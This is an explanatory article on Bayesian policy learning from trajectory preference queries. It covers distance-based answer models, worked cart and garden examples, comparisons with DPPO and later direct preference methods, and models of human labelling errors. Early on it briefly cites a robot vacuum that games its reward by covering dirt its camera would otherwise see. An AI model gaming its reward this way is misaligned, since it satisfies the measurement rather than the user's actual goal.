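# Bayesian policy learning from trajectory preference queries

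## Learning a behaviour from comparisons of short clips

Bayesian policy learning from trajectory preference queries teaches a behaviour to an automated agent, such as a robot or a simulated vehicle, by asking a person to compare pairs of short recorded clips. The person only picks the clip that comes closer to what she wants, so she doesn't have to perform the behaviour or write a formula that scores it. A computer uses her answers to build a probability distribution over the ways she might want the agent to behave, and uses that distribution to choose the next pair. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) introduced the method and tested it on four small simulated control tasks, with a program answering in place of a person.

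The method is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act to collect as much reward as possible. Unlike most reinforcement learning methods, it does not require somebody to supply the reward.

### A behaviour that is easy to recognise and hard to specify

One of the four tasks is to keep a bicycle upright. The simulator originated in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). The 2012 version describes the bicycle by its lean, the angle of its handlebars, and the speed at which each is changing. At every step the controller picks one of five actions: twist the handlebars one way or the other, shift the rider's weight to one side or the other, or do nothing. Three hundred steps cover only a few seconds of riding, so a person demonstrating good balancing would have to make about a hundred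 choices a second. Nobody can choose that fast, but almost anyone can watch two riders for a few seconds and tell which is steadier.

The usual alternative to a demonstration is a reward function, a formula that assigns a number to each situation according to how desirable it is. Such formulas are hard to get right. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera sees no dirt, and so may learn to cover the dirt up. It also notes that a designer often has to trade several goals against each other without knowing how much of one is worth giving up for another. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) discusses a published model of cancer treatment whose designers had to choose four thresholds and eight scores, including a reward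 of −60 for the patient's death. The designers observed that these choices strongly influenced the results.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) pointed out in *APRIL* that in swarm robotics, where many simple robots act together, an expert can hardly write a reward or demonstrate what each robot should do, but can often still rank the behaviours she is shown. The bicycle task is a milder case because it has a workable reward, which is a penalty that grows with the lean plus a fixed penalty for falling. Wilson and colleagues hid this reward from the learner and used it only to grade the result, so the task stands in for behaviours that have no such formula.

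### States, policies and clips

Wilson and colleagues model the problem as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a distribution P₀ over starting states, and a reward R(s) for being in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In this application, the learner never observes R.

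A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The 2012 experiments use a softmax policy:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(φ(s)·θ_a) / Σ_b exp(φ(s)·θ_b)

Here φ(s) is a list of features, which are numbers computed from the state, and θ_a is a list of weights for action a. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results gives the action's score, and the exponentials turn the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If two actions score 1 and 0, the agent takes the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time; if they score 5 and 0, it does so more than 99% of the time. The bicycle policy has 20 features and five actions, so 100 numbers determine it. These numbers are the policy parameters θ, and learning the behaviour means finding good values for them.

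Running a policy for K steps from a start state s₀ produces a trajectory, or clip:

ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, a_{K−1}, s_K)

The policy picks actions at random according to the probabilities above, and the environment may also be random, so the same policy can produce different clips from the same start state. The probability of a clip is the product, over its K steps, of the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the action leads to the next state. To produce clips, the learner needs a simulator that takes any start state, policy and length K and returns a sampled clip. Wilson and colleagues call this a strong simulator, and other authors call it a generative model.

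### From answers to a probability distribution

A trajectory preference query is a pair of clips of equal length that begin in the same state. A person says which clip is more like the behaviour she has in mind, and the learner records the pair and her answer, y = 1 for the first clip and y = 0 for the second. She cannot declare a tie. A clip is normally much shorter than the task. In the bicycle task, for example, the bicycle has to stay up for 30,000 steps, but each clip lasts only 300.

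The method treats the person as someone who has a definite policy in mind, the target policy θ*, and it treats her answers as clues to what that policy is. Bayesian inference is the standard way to reason from clues of this kind, and it needs two ingredients. The prior is a probability distribution over θ that holds before anyone has answered anything. In the 2012 experiments it is a bell curve centred on zero for each parameter, with a variance of 2, which favours small weights and hence policies that do not commit too firmly to one action. The likelihood, or answer model, gives the probability of each answer on the supposition that a given θ is the target. In the 2012 paper it depends on how far each clip lies from the clips that θ would itself produce. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, the distribution over θ once the answers D are in:

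P(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ P(y | ξ_i, ξ_j, θ)

The product runs over all the queries so far. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one still has to rescale the result to make the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose there are only two candidate policies, A and B, which start out equally probable, and the person prefers the left-hand clip. She would give that answer with probability 0.9 if A were the target and 0.3 if B were. Multiplying each by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.45 and 0.15, which rescale to probabilities of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. B is still possible, and a later answer can shift the odds back. When policies have 100 continuous parameters, the candidates can't all be listed, so the learner uses a finite sample of policies drawn from the posterior.

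### The learning loop

Wirth and colleagues wrote the procedure out as pseudocode. In words it runs as follows.

1. Draw a start state from a distribution that the designer supplies, and draw two policies from the current posterior. Before the first answer, the posterior is simply the prior.
2. Run both policies in the simulator from that state for K steps. The two clips form a candidate query.
3. Either accept the candidate or generate more of them and keep the most promising, according to a selection rule.
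4. Show the chosen pair to the person and record her answer.
5. Update the posterior with the new answer, draw fresh policies from it, and go back to the first step.
6. When the budget of questions runs out, return the policy with the highest posterior probability among those sampled, the MAP policy (for *maximum a posteriori*).

At first, the learner draws each pair of policies from a very broad distribution, and most of them ride badly. As the person answers more queries, the posterior narrows and more of the clips come from policies that her earlier answers support, so she spends more of her time comparing plausible attempts. The learner maintains a distribution over policies from the start and takes the final policy directly from it, without estimating a reward and then training an agent to maximise it.

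### Predecessors

Wilson and colleagues based their model of human error in comparing clips on earlier work that did not involve agents. In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) modelled how a person chooses between items, such as two films. They assumed that each item has a hidden value and that random bell-curve noise blurs these values when the person chooses, so mistakes are more common the closer the two values are.

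In 2011, Cheng and colleagues brought preferences into reinforcement learning by comparing single actions. Their program simulated the outcome of each action in a given state, compared the outcomes and learned to rank the actions. In the standard control tasks, it scored the outcomes with a known reward rather than asking a human. In the cancer model, they avoided the reward of −60 by comparing treatments directly. When the patient survived both treatments, one counted as at least as good as the other if it led to no greater toxicity and no larger a tumour. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues then built a general framework on comparisons between whole trajectories in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), though their experiments still derived the comparisons from simulated outcomes.

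*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) is the most closely related work. In it, a robot shows a complete behaviour, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the robot uses the rankings to estimate how good a new behaviour would be before showing it. In a maze task, where a program again played the expert and each behaviour lasted 2,000 steps, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 for a search that used the expert's preferences directly and learned no estimate.

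Wilson and colleagues objected that such an expert must judge how often a behaviour visits each part of the state space and know how well the underlying policy performs overall. This seems to overstate the burden, since Akrour and colleagues say the expert need only know which of two behaviours is better able to reach the goal. The two methods do differ in the length of the behaviour being compared, however, and Akrour and colleagues suspected that an expert's likes and dislikes may concern a fragment of a trajectory more than the whole.

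### Why short clips from a shared start

One advantage of clips is that comparing them requires less foresight. To judge which of two actions is better in a given state, or which of two states is better, a person has to foresee where each will lead in the long run. A clip shows her some of the consequences. Wirth and colleagues therefore regard comparisons of trajectories as the least demanding kind of question for an expert. The learner's task is harder, though, because it has to work out which of the many actions in a clip led to the preference.

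Preferences between clips are easier to interpret when both clips begin in the same state. If one clip begins with the bicycle upright and the other with it already toppling, a preference for the first may reflect the starting position rather than the riding. When both begin in the same state, any systematic difference comes from the policies. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could cope with different start states. That same year, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, used clips that generally began in different states and still trained simulated robots and game-playing agents successfully. It collected answers in a way closely modelled on the 2012 paper. Its learner was of a different kind, because it learned a reward from the comparisons, but the result suggests that a shared start is convenient but not necessary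 for preference learning in general.

Wilson and colleagues believed that experts would find pairs of short clips "intuitive and manageable", but gave no measurements. Christiano and colleagues later reported that their paid raters watched clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds on average to answer. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame of video. Very short clips saved little time, because raters needed a while to grasp the situation, and in the Atari game Qbert short clips could be confusing. Clips can evidently be too short as well as too long, and a length that suits one task may not suit another.

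### Four assumptions

The method depends on four things being true, or nearly true, of the task and the person.

- A target policy exists within the chosen family. For the bicycle, some setting of the 100 weights must ride the way the person wants. If none does, more answers can only lead the learner to whichever available policy explains them best.
- The person's answers reflect closeness to that target. This is different from asking which clip is better. A rider who stays upright by an unusual technique may do well and still look unlike the target, in which case the answer model predicts that the person will tend to reject the clip.
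- A simulator is available that can start in any state. Cheng and colleagues, who needed one too, called this a strong assumption. Akrour and colleagues did without it because simulating a swarm becomes disproportionately expensive as the swarm grows, and because real robots differ slightly from one another as they leave the factory.
- The designer can supply sensible start states for the queries. From most configurations the simulated bicycle goes into a spiral that no policy can correct, so two clips from such a start reveal almost nothing about the policies behind them. Wilson and colleagues drew bicycle starts only from near the balanced position, which presupposes that someone knows where that is. Christiano and colleagues abandoned the assumption for their larger tasks, where a state picked at random is generally one that the agent could never reach.

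## How an answer becomes evidence about a policy

Wilson and colleagues based the answer model on distances between clips. A candidate policy therefore becomes more probable when the clips it would produce are closer to the clip the person chose than to the one they rejected.

### From two clips to a probability

In a small worked example, a cart starts at position 0 on a track. At each of two steps, a controller pushes it one metre to the right (action +1) or to the left (action −1). In the first clip, ξ_i, the cart goes right twice, through positions 0, 1 and 2. In the second, ξ_j, it goes right and then left, through positions 0, 1 and 0.

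The calculation starts with the distance between two clips. The learner lines them up step by step, measures how far apart the states are and how far apart the actions are, and adds up the results:

f(ξ, ξ′) = Σ_t ( ‖s_t − s′_t‖ + ‖a_t − a′_t‖ )

The double bars mean the straight-line length of a difference. The two cart clips differ by 2 in their final positions and by 2 in their second actions, so f = 4.

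Since one policy can produce many clips, its distance from a given clip has to be an average. Let ξ* be a clip that policy θ produces from the same start state as ξ and over the same number of steps. Then

d(ξ, θ) = E[ f(ξ, ξ*) ]

where E is the average over everything θ might do, with likelier clips counting for more. Take a policy that pushes right with probability 0.9 at every step. It goes right twice with probability 0.81, right then left with 0.09, left then right with 0.09, and left twice with 0.01. These four clips lie at distances 0, 4, 6 and 10 from ξ_i, which gives d(ξ_i, θ) = 0.36 + 0.54 + 0.10 = 1.0. The same sum for ξ_j comes to 3.84. Even the clip that this policy is most likely to produce has a distance above zero, because the policy does not always do the same thing. In a realistic task nobody can list all the clips, and the learner has to estimate the average from simulated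 ones.

The answer model then subtracts the first clip's distance from the second's, d(ξ_j, θ) − d(ξ_i, θ). The result is positive when the first clip is closer, and here it is 2.84. Wirth and colleagues print the terms in the opposite order, which would make the closer clip the less likely choice, but their description in words agrees with the 2012 version.

Finally, the model allows for mistakes. It assumes that a random error ε, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and spread σr, disturbs the person's judgement, and that she picks the first clip whenever the difference exceeds ε. The probability of that is

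P(y = 1 | ξ_i, ξ_j, θ) = Φ( [d(ξ_j, θ) − d(ξ_i, θ)] / σr )

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.98. The noise scale σr sets how large a difference must be for answers to be reliable. With σr = 1, the value in the 2012 experiments, the answer "first clip" has a probability of 0.998 under the policy that pushes right 90% of the time.

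The difference cannot exceed f, the distance between the two clips, because of the triangle inequality. So when two clips are nearly alike, every candidate policy gives both answers a probability near one half, and the learner gains almost no information by asking.

### Three candidate policies

Suppose the learner has three candidate policies for the cart, which differ only in how often they push right, and starts by giving each a probability of one third. The person sees the two clips and picks the first.

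| Candidate | Probability of pushing right | Distance to first clip | Distance to second clip | Difference ÷ σr | Probability of the answer "first" | Posterior after that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.775 | 2.25 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 0.933 | 0.586 |
| B | 0.618 | 3.82 | 3.82 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.314 |
| C | 0.500 | 5.00 | 4.00 | −1 | 0.159 | 0.100 |

The last column is each answer probability divided by the sum of all three, 1.592. Candidate A is now almost six times as probable as C. B is equally far from both clips, so either answer would have been equally likely if B were the target. B's probability falls from 0.333 to 0.314 only because the average probability of the actual answer across the three candidates was slightly above 0.5. If the person had picked the second clip instead, the posterior would have been 0.047 for A, 0.355 for B and 0.597 for C.

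Candidate C tosses a fair coin at every step, so it is equally likely to produce either clip, yet the model gives the second clip a probability of 0.841. In that clip the cart goes right and then left, which brings it back to the middle of the region that C's clips cover, so the clip is nearer on average to the others. A clip can therefore have a low average distance because it is central, even if the policy is not especially likely to produce it.

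### Likeness and success

The formula measures similarity to the target, not success at the task. The two often agree, but they differ when a task can be done well in more than one way.

For example, a delivery robot might have four steps to cross a garden from (0, 0) to a door at (4, 0), going around a flower bed. The person's target policy always goes round the left side, through (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1). In one clip, the robot goes round the right side, through (1, −1), (2, −1) and (3, −1), and reaches the door. In the other, it sets off to the left and stops for good at (2, 1). Counting positions only, the successful clip is 6 away from the target's path, because it is 2 away at three of the steps. The stalled clip is about 3.2 away. With σr = 1, the answer model therefore gives a probability of 0.997 that the person will prefer the stalled clip, even though the robot never reaches the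 door in it.

A more flexible target removes this error but allows a different one. If the target goes left or right with equal probability, a clip of the robot going round the right side matches half of the target's clips exactly and is 6 away from the other half, for an average distance of 3. A clip of the robot driving straight through the flower bed is 3 away from both routes, so its average distance is also 3. The model therefore gives the two clips even odds, although the target never touches the flowers.

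Whether this matters depends on how the person chooses her answers. She may well answer as the formula predicts if she looks only for likeness to her target, but she won't if she just wants the parcel delivered. The experiments by Wilson and colleagues can't show how real people answer, because their simulated expert computed its answers from the same distances to a hidden target policy.

### Choosing the distance

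The predicted answer depends heavily on the units, as candidate B shows. For B, the position terms favour the second clip by 0.47 and the action terms favour the first by the same amount, so they cancel and the odds are even. If the learner recorded positions in centimetres, the position terms would be a hundred times larger and the predicted probability of "second" would be almost 1. In kilometres, the position terms would be close to zero and the probability of "first" would rise to 0.68. The cart, the clips and the policy are the same in each case. Adjusting σr doesn't remove this dependence, because it rescales the position and action terms together.

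The bicycle task has the same difficulty. Each action combines a twist of the handlebars, coded −1, 0 or 1, with a shift of the rider's weight, coded −0.02, 0 or 0.02. If the distance uses these numbers unscaled, two riders who twist in opposite directions differ by 2 at that step, while two who lean in opposite directions differ by 0.04. The bicycle counts as fallen when it tilts more than π/15 radians (12 degrees), so two bicycles at opposite limits of balance differ by only 0.42 in tilt, which is less than any single difference in steering. A person watching the clips would probably attend to the tilt and may not be able to see the force on the handlebars at all.

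Adding up distances step by step has two more weaknesses. The formula compares the tenth step of one clip with the tenth step of the other, so a swinging motion that is half a cycle late can count as completely different from the target's, even though a viewer would call it the same movement. The total also grows with the length of the clip. An average gap of 0.01 per step adds up to about 0.1 over 10 steps and 3 over 300 steps, which raises the answer probability from 0.54 to 0.999.

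Wirth and colleagues object more generally that the method needs a meaningful distance, which is hard to define in many domains and requires considerable knowledge of the task. They single out state spaces that have many continuous dimensions and those that are not continuous. In camera images, for example, a change of lighting can affect a pixel-by-pixel comparison more than a change in the position of a small ball. With discrete states, such as the rooms of a building, the difference between room 3 and room 4 means nothing unless someone numbered the rooms so that it would.

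Wilson and colleagues note that a more sophisticated comparison could easily replace their simple sum. Mathematically this is true, since nothing else in the answer model would have to change. But the designer would have to decide which differences between behaviours matter and how much, and asking for preferences was appealing partly because it avoided such decisions.

### Policies that are far from both clips

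The formula depends only on the difference between the two distances. The answer "first" has a probability of 0.933 under a policy at distances 2 and 3.5 from the two clips, and also under a policy at distances 40 and 41.5. The answer therefore supports both policies equally, even though the second would do nothing resembling either clip.

An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, met the same problem in a close relative of the 2012 model. Their method, DPPO, also favours policies that lie closer to the preferred clip than to the rejected one, but it measures closeness differently. At each state in a recorded clip, it asks how far the policy's action would be from the action in the recording, and it averages these gaps over the clip:

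d(π, σ) = average over t of E[ ‖ã − a_t‖ ], with ã drawn from π at state s_t

Here π is the policy and σ is the clip. DPPO uses states only as the places where the policy has to act, so it needs no distance between states and avoids much of the survey's objection. It also needs no simulator to find out where the policy would have gone, and the two clips need not share a start state. An and colleagues say the main obstacles to using the 2012 method on large datasets of recorded behaviour are the shared start state and the need to produce clips from the policy in training. However, DPPO does not account for the consequences of actions, so a small steering error that soon topples the bicycle counts no more than an equally small error that does no harm.

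DPPO turns the distances into a score with a logistic curve, which has nearly the same S shape as Φ. Write d_w for the distance to the preferred clip and d_l for the distance to the rejected one. The score is the logarithm of

exp(−d_w) / [ exp(−d_w) + exp(−λ·d_l) ]

With λ = 1, only the difference between the two distances matters, as in 2012. Distances of 1 from the preferred clip and 2 from the rejected clip give 0.73, the same value as distances of 11 and 12. An and colleagues therefore set λ below 1, which reduces the credit for being far from the rejected clip. With λ = 0.5, distances of 1 and 2 give 0.5, while distances of 11 and 12 give less than 0.01, which heavily penalizes drifting away from both clips. As λ approaches zero, the rejected clip loses its influence and the policy learns to imitate the preferred one.

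With this repair, the values for the two possible answers no longer always add up to one. For example, if both clips lie at distance 2 and λ is 0.5, the expression gives 0.27 for "first clip preferred" and 0.27 for "second clip preferred". These values are not probabilities of the two answers, so the formula can't replace Φ in the posterior without further changes. This is harmless in DPPO, which only looks for the policy with the best score.

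The original method may also need the repair less than a method that learns from a fixed collection of comparisons. It draws its queries from policies that are still probable, so if a strange policy survives the early answers, a clip of its behavior will eventually appear in a query, and the person can reject it.

### What happened with human answers

DPPO is relevant to the 2012 model mainly because people supplied its comparisons. An and colleagues used 100 to 500 human-labelled pairs per task, most of them from an earlier project. The tasks came from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behaviour for training agents without new trials. They included simulated walking and running robots (Gym), a robotic hand that manipulates a pen, and a robot arm that works in a kitchen. The main method compared with DPPO first learned a reward from the same comparisons, then trained a policy on that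 reward with a standard algorithm called IQL. An and colleagues also ran IQL with the true reward. In the table below, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Task group | Reward learned from comparisons | DPPO | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym, average of six | 67.8 | 78.8 | 82.7 |
| Pen, average of two | 48.0 | 75.7 | 52.6 |
| Kitchen, average of two | 44.1 | 51.0 | 54.7 |

DPPO had the higher average in every group of tasks, though the rival method scored slightly higher on two of the six Gym tasks. In the pen tasks, where each action has 24 dimensions, DPPO also outperformed training on the true reward. Part of its advantage came from a separate step, in which DPPO trains a neural network to predict the human answers and then uses it to label a much larger set of clips. This step includes a term that keeps the network's predictions for overlapping clips from differing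 greatly. When An and colleagues added that term to the rival method, its kitchen average rose to 49.4, close to DPPO's. The gap on the pen tasks remained large, with DPPO at 75.7 and the rival at 51.8.

These results show that closeness to preferred clips can be a useful training signal when real people provide the preferences, but not that people judge by closeness. For the running robot, An and colleagues labelled the clips themselves, under instructions to favour the agent that moved further forward or, in a tie, the one with the steadier posture. In the kitchen, the better clip was the one with more of the assigned jobs completed. Both criteria measure success without reference to a target policy. An and colleagues also tested only action distances, trained a single policy instead of keeping a distribution over policies as the 2012 method does, and did not choose which queries to ask.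 They add that their method does not model mistaken labels, which the 2012 formula does.

Later comparisons were much less favourable to DPPO. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that agents can score well on D4RL even when they train on wrong rewards, so D4RL is a weak test of whether a method has learned the preferences. On a new dataset of eight robot-arm tasks, with 500 comparisons each, DPPO succeeded in about 15% of attempts on average. Training on a plain learned reward raised the average to about 40% and gave better results on seven of the eight tasks. For instance, DPPO opened a drawer in 36% of attempts, compared with 98% for the learned-reward method. Doubling the number of comparisons barely changed DPPO's average.

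*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks DPPO last of five methods on the same tasks, but it reuses the DPPO figures from the 2024 paper rather than testing DPPO again. In both papers, a program generated the answers from the true reward. That setting favours methods that infer a reward, so DPPO's poor results may not carry over to human answers. The results do suggest that DPPO's success depends heavily on the data. Much of the robot-arm data came from agents that were still learning, and a policy that stays close to the better of two mediocre clips may remain mediocre.

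### Scoring by probability instead of distance

More recent work on learning policies directly from comparisons has mostly dropped distances. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, ask how probable each clip's actions are under the policy. If π(ξ) is the product of those probabilities over the clip, the probability that the person prefers the first clip is

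π(ξ_i)^α / [ π(ξ_i)^α + π(ξ_j)^α ]

where α sets how sharply the answer depends on the gap, much as 1/σr does in the 2012 model. For the cart, with α = 1, this works out to exactly the probability of pushing right, so candidates A, B and C give the answer "first" probabilities of 0.775, 0.618 and 0.5. The coin-tossing candidate now predicts an even split, and changing metres to centimetres alters nothing. The posterior after one answer would be 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26, a gentler update than before.

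The two values in this formula always add up to one, so it could replace Φ in the posterior directly, although Khorasani and colleagues use it to train a single policy. A single action that the policy would almost never take can outweigh hundreds that fit the policy. When actions are discrete, the formula treats a slightly different push as no more similar to the policy's choice than an opposite one. As in the 2012 paper, a policy isn't penalized for making both clips very improbable, because only the ratio of their probabilities matters. The evidence so far comes from simulation. The method matched or beat a strong reward-based algorithm on six control tasks, using preferences generated from estimated rewards, and did better than learned-reward methods in a small grid world.

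Probabilities can also reconcile likeness with success. On one account of human preferences, people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. In the garden, a clip of the robot taking the equally short route on the right has no regret, while a clip of it stalling has a lot. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) builds on a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a framework in which the best policy keeps some randomness and takes better actions more often. In this framework, the logarithm of an action's probability under the best policy measures how good the action is compared with the alternatives. If the target is a policy of this kind, the clip that is more probable under the target is also the one with less regret. The garden robot's target would then use both routes, and a clip through the flower bed would score badly.

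Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that existing methods often distort the likelihood by treating clips as if an optimal policy had produced them. They propose a regret model that accounts for which policy produced each clip, and they report significant improvements on simulated control tasks. Given the clips, the 2012 formula does not depend on the policies that produced them, even though the learner knows exactly what those policies were.

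To judge regret, a person has to know what the best behaviour would achieve. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, make the less demanding assumption that she judges a clip by the reward earned during it plus a rough guess at what the same policy would go on to earn. This also favours the robot that reaches the door. Their method trains a policy directly from short clips with different start states, and on three simulated robots it beat three other direct methods at the longest task length, given a suitable clip length. It also needs a very large number of answers. The experiments estimated each preference from 50 simulated replies, which implies about 4.5 million replies in a training run with tasks of 1,000 steps and clips of 50. Assmus and colleagues accept that this restricts the method to settings where feedback is easy to obtain.

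*RoDiF* (2026) adapts the direct approach to robot diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. To use answers about whole clips, it assumes that each step of the preferred clip is probably better than the step at the same moment in the other. One answer then counts as many small comparisons, but this is a strong assumption when a person chose because of a single stumble. The 2012 model also matches clips moment by moment, but it adds up the distances before relating them to the answer, so a preferred clip can still contain bad steps.

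## When the person answers wrongly

People sometimes pick the wrong clip, either because the two are hard to tell apart or because their attention slips. The 2012 answer model allows for frequent mistakes between similar clips but almost none from inattention. Since the posterior multiplies together the probabilities of all the answers so far, a single slip of attention can distort it long afterward.

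### Close calls and the length of clips

With σr = 1, Wilson and colleagues' model predicts that a person errs 31% of the time when the two clips' distances from the target differ by 0.5, 16% when they differ by 1, 2.3% when they differ by 2, and about three times in 100,000 when they differ by 4. The predicted error rate never exceeds 50%, the rate expected from random guessing.

The 2012 model adds one random error to the difference, whereas Chu and Ghahramani add a separate error to each value, which gives the difference a spread of √2 times σ. Wirth and colleagues include this √2 when they print the 2012 model, but the original does not have it. Adding it would raise the error rate at a difference of 1 from 16% to 24%.

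Wilson and colleagues set σr to 1 in all four tasks and did not learn it from the answers. Since distances add up over a clip, fixing σr amounts to assuming that long clips are much easier to judge than short ones.

Suppose one clip is closer to the target by an average of 0.05 per step. Over 10 steps the difference adds up to 0.5, and the person errs 31% of the time. Over 300 steps it adds up to 15, and the predicted error rate is below one in 10⁵⁰.

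Longer clips give a viewer more information, so some improvement in her accuracy is plausible. If she made a small independent misjudgement at every step, her total error would grow with the square root of the clip's length. The σr for 300 steps would then have to be about 5.5 times the value for 10 steps, and she would err 0.3% of the time in this example. If she instead judged each clip by its average closeness, σr would have to be 30 times as large, and her error rate would stay at 31%. We can't tell from the 2012 experiments which is right, because they used a simulated expert.

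### One careless answer

Christiano and colleagues predict answers with a logistic curve, in a form known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(first clip preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here z is the difference between the two clips' total rewards under the learner's estimated reward function. The formula needs no σr because the scale of the rewards is learned too, and doubling all the rewards makes every predicted answer more certain. The 2012 distances come in fixed units, so the designer must set the noise scale separately.

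The logistic curve has thicker tails than the bell-curve model. Far from zero, its error rate shrinks like exp(−z), while the Gaussian rate shrinks roughly like exp(−z²/2). Both still approach zero, and Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so the error rate never falls below 5%:

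P(first clip preferred) = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−z)) + 0.05

The table gives the error rate under each model. To make the curves comparable, z in the logistic columns is 1.7 times the difference, which brings the logistic curve very close to Φ near the middle.

| Difference ÷ σr | Gaussian | Logistic | Logistic with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.4% | 18.9% |
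| 2 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.61% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.02% | 5.0% |

The bottom row matters when the person makes a mistake there. Suppose earlier answers have made policy A, the true target, 99 times as probable as policy B. The next query is easy because the first clip is closer to A by 5. B is equally far from both clips, so each answer has a probability of 0.5 under B. The person glances away and picks the second clip.

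| Answer model | Probability of this answer under A | Probability of A afterwards | Correct answers to similar queries needed to restore A to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.0000003 | 0.00006 | 21 |
| Logistic | 0.0002 | 0.04 | 12 |
| Logistic with 10% random answers | 0.05 | 0.91 | 4 |

Under the Gaussian model, one wrong answer makes a learner that was nearly certain of the right policy nearly certain of the wrong one. The damage grows quickly with the difference. At a difference of 15, as in the 300-step example above, the learner would need 167 correct answers to recover. A learner with continuous parameters can reduce the damage by moving to policies that predict a smaller difference, so the effect would usually be smaller than with only two candidates.

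Allowing for random answers slows learning only slightly. Each correct answer to such a query multiplies the odds on A by 1.9 instead of 2, so ten of them multiply the odds by about 610 instead of 1,024. The allowance also prevents any single answer from shifting the odds between two policies by more than a factor of 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05). The 2012 model could adopt the same allowance by replacing Φ with 0.9Φ + 0.05.

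The 10% figure was an assumption, and perception research, where such slips are called lapses, might provide a better one. *Psychophysical measurements in children* explains that nobody can identify individual lapses from the answers alone, but that their rate lowers the maximum accuracy a person can reach. Someone who lapses on 5% of trials gets at most 97.5% right, even on the easiest ones. Researchers can therefore estimate this maximum along with the rest of the curve. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* lets it vary between 90% and 100% when fitting a bell-curve model, which reduces the bias that isolated lapses cause.

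However, estimating a ceiling requires easy questions. Tests that adapt their difficulty to the person usually contain too few, so some researchers add "catch trials" with an obvious right answer. A preference learner that queries only pairs whose answers it can't yet predict would have the same gap in its data, and might need to include a few pairs whose answers are already clear.

### No way to say "I can't tell"

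The 2012 query has no neutral answer, so a person who finds the clips equally close has to guess. Suppose the clips are also equally close under policy A, but policy B puts the first closer by 2. If she guesses the first clip, the odds of B over A nearly double, and if she guesses the second, they fall by a factor of about 22. The guesses favour A on average, but any single guess is as likely to favour B as A, whereas an answer of "equal" would have favoured A every time.

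Christiano and colleagues gave their raters two neutral options. If a rater called the clips equally good, the learner treated the answer as half a vote for each, which pushes the clips' predicted rewards together. If the rater said she could not compare them, the learner discarded the pair. They found that ties from a simulated rater still carried significant information, as long as they were not too common.

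Neutral answers would matter most at the beginning, when the learner's policies are poor. If two clips both show a bicycle falling over, the person may have no preference because both are so far from good riding.

### Treating the person's reliability as unknown

*Interactive Robot Education* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2013) presents Interactive Bayesian Policy Search (IBPS), which does not need an exact noise scale. IBPS describes a behaviour by a list u of how often the robot visits each state, with later visits counting for less. The behaviour's utility is the sum of these numbers weighted by a hidden vector w, and IBPS keeps a probability distribution over w. The person's answers depend on the difference in utility between two behaviours, z = w·(u − u′). The vector w has length 1, which fixes the scale of z.

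The noise has a width δ. When the utilities differ by δ or more, the person always picks the better behaviour. Below that, her reliability rises in a straight line:

P(u preferred | z, δ) = 1/2 + z/(2δ), if |z| < δ

For example, with δ = 0.4, she picks the better behaviour 75% of the time when the difference is 0.2 and every time when it is 0.4.

Since nobody knows δ, Akrour and colleagues average over all values from 0 to a limit M, treating them as equally likely. For a positive z below M, the person is certain to answer correctly if δ is less than z and follows the ramp if δ is greater:

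(1/M) × [ ∫₀^z 1 dδ + ∫_z^M (1/2 + z/(2δ)) dδ ]

The first integral is z and the second is (M − z)/2 + (z/2)·log(M/z), where log is the natural logarithm. Adding them and dividing by M gives

P(u preferred | z) = 1/2 + (z/2M) × (1 + log(M/|z|))

The same expression holds for negative z, and at z = 0 the probability is one half. The curve is S-shaped, much like the Gaussian one. With M = 3, the error rate is 15% at a difference of 1 and 3% at a difference of 2. The designer still has to choose M, but it is easy to interpret as the largest difference in utility that anyone could get the wrong way round. The simple formula also let Akrour and colleagues bound how much noise reduces the value of a query.

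Akrour and colleagues considered giving each person a single fixed δ but decided against it, because one abnormally large mistake could stop the learner from finding weights that explain all the other answers. Instead, they let δ take a new value at every answer. This is safer and suits people who change their minds, though they acknowledged that it might slow learning. It also means that the learner treats a person's answers as no more reliable after a long run of consistent answers than it did at the start.

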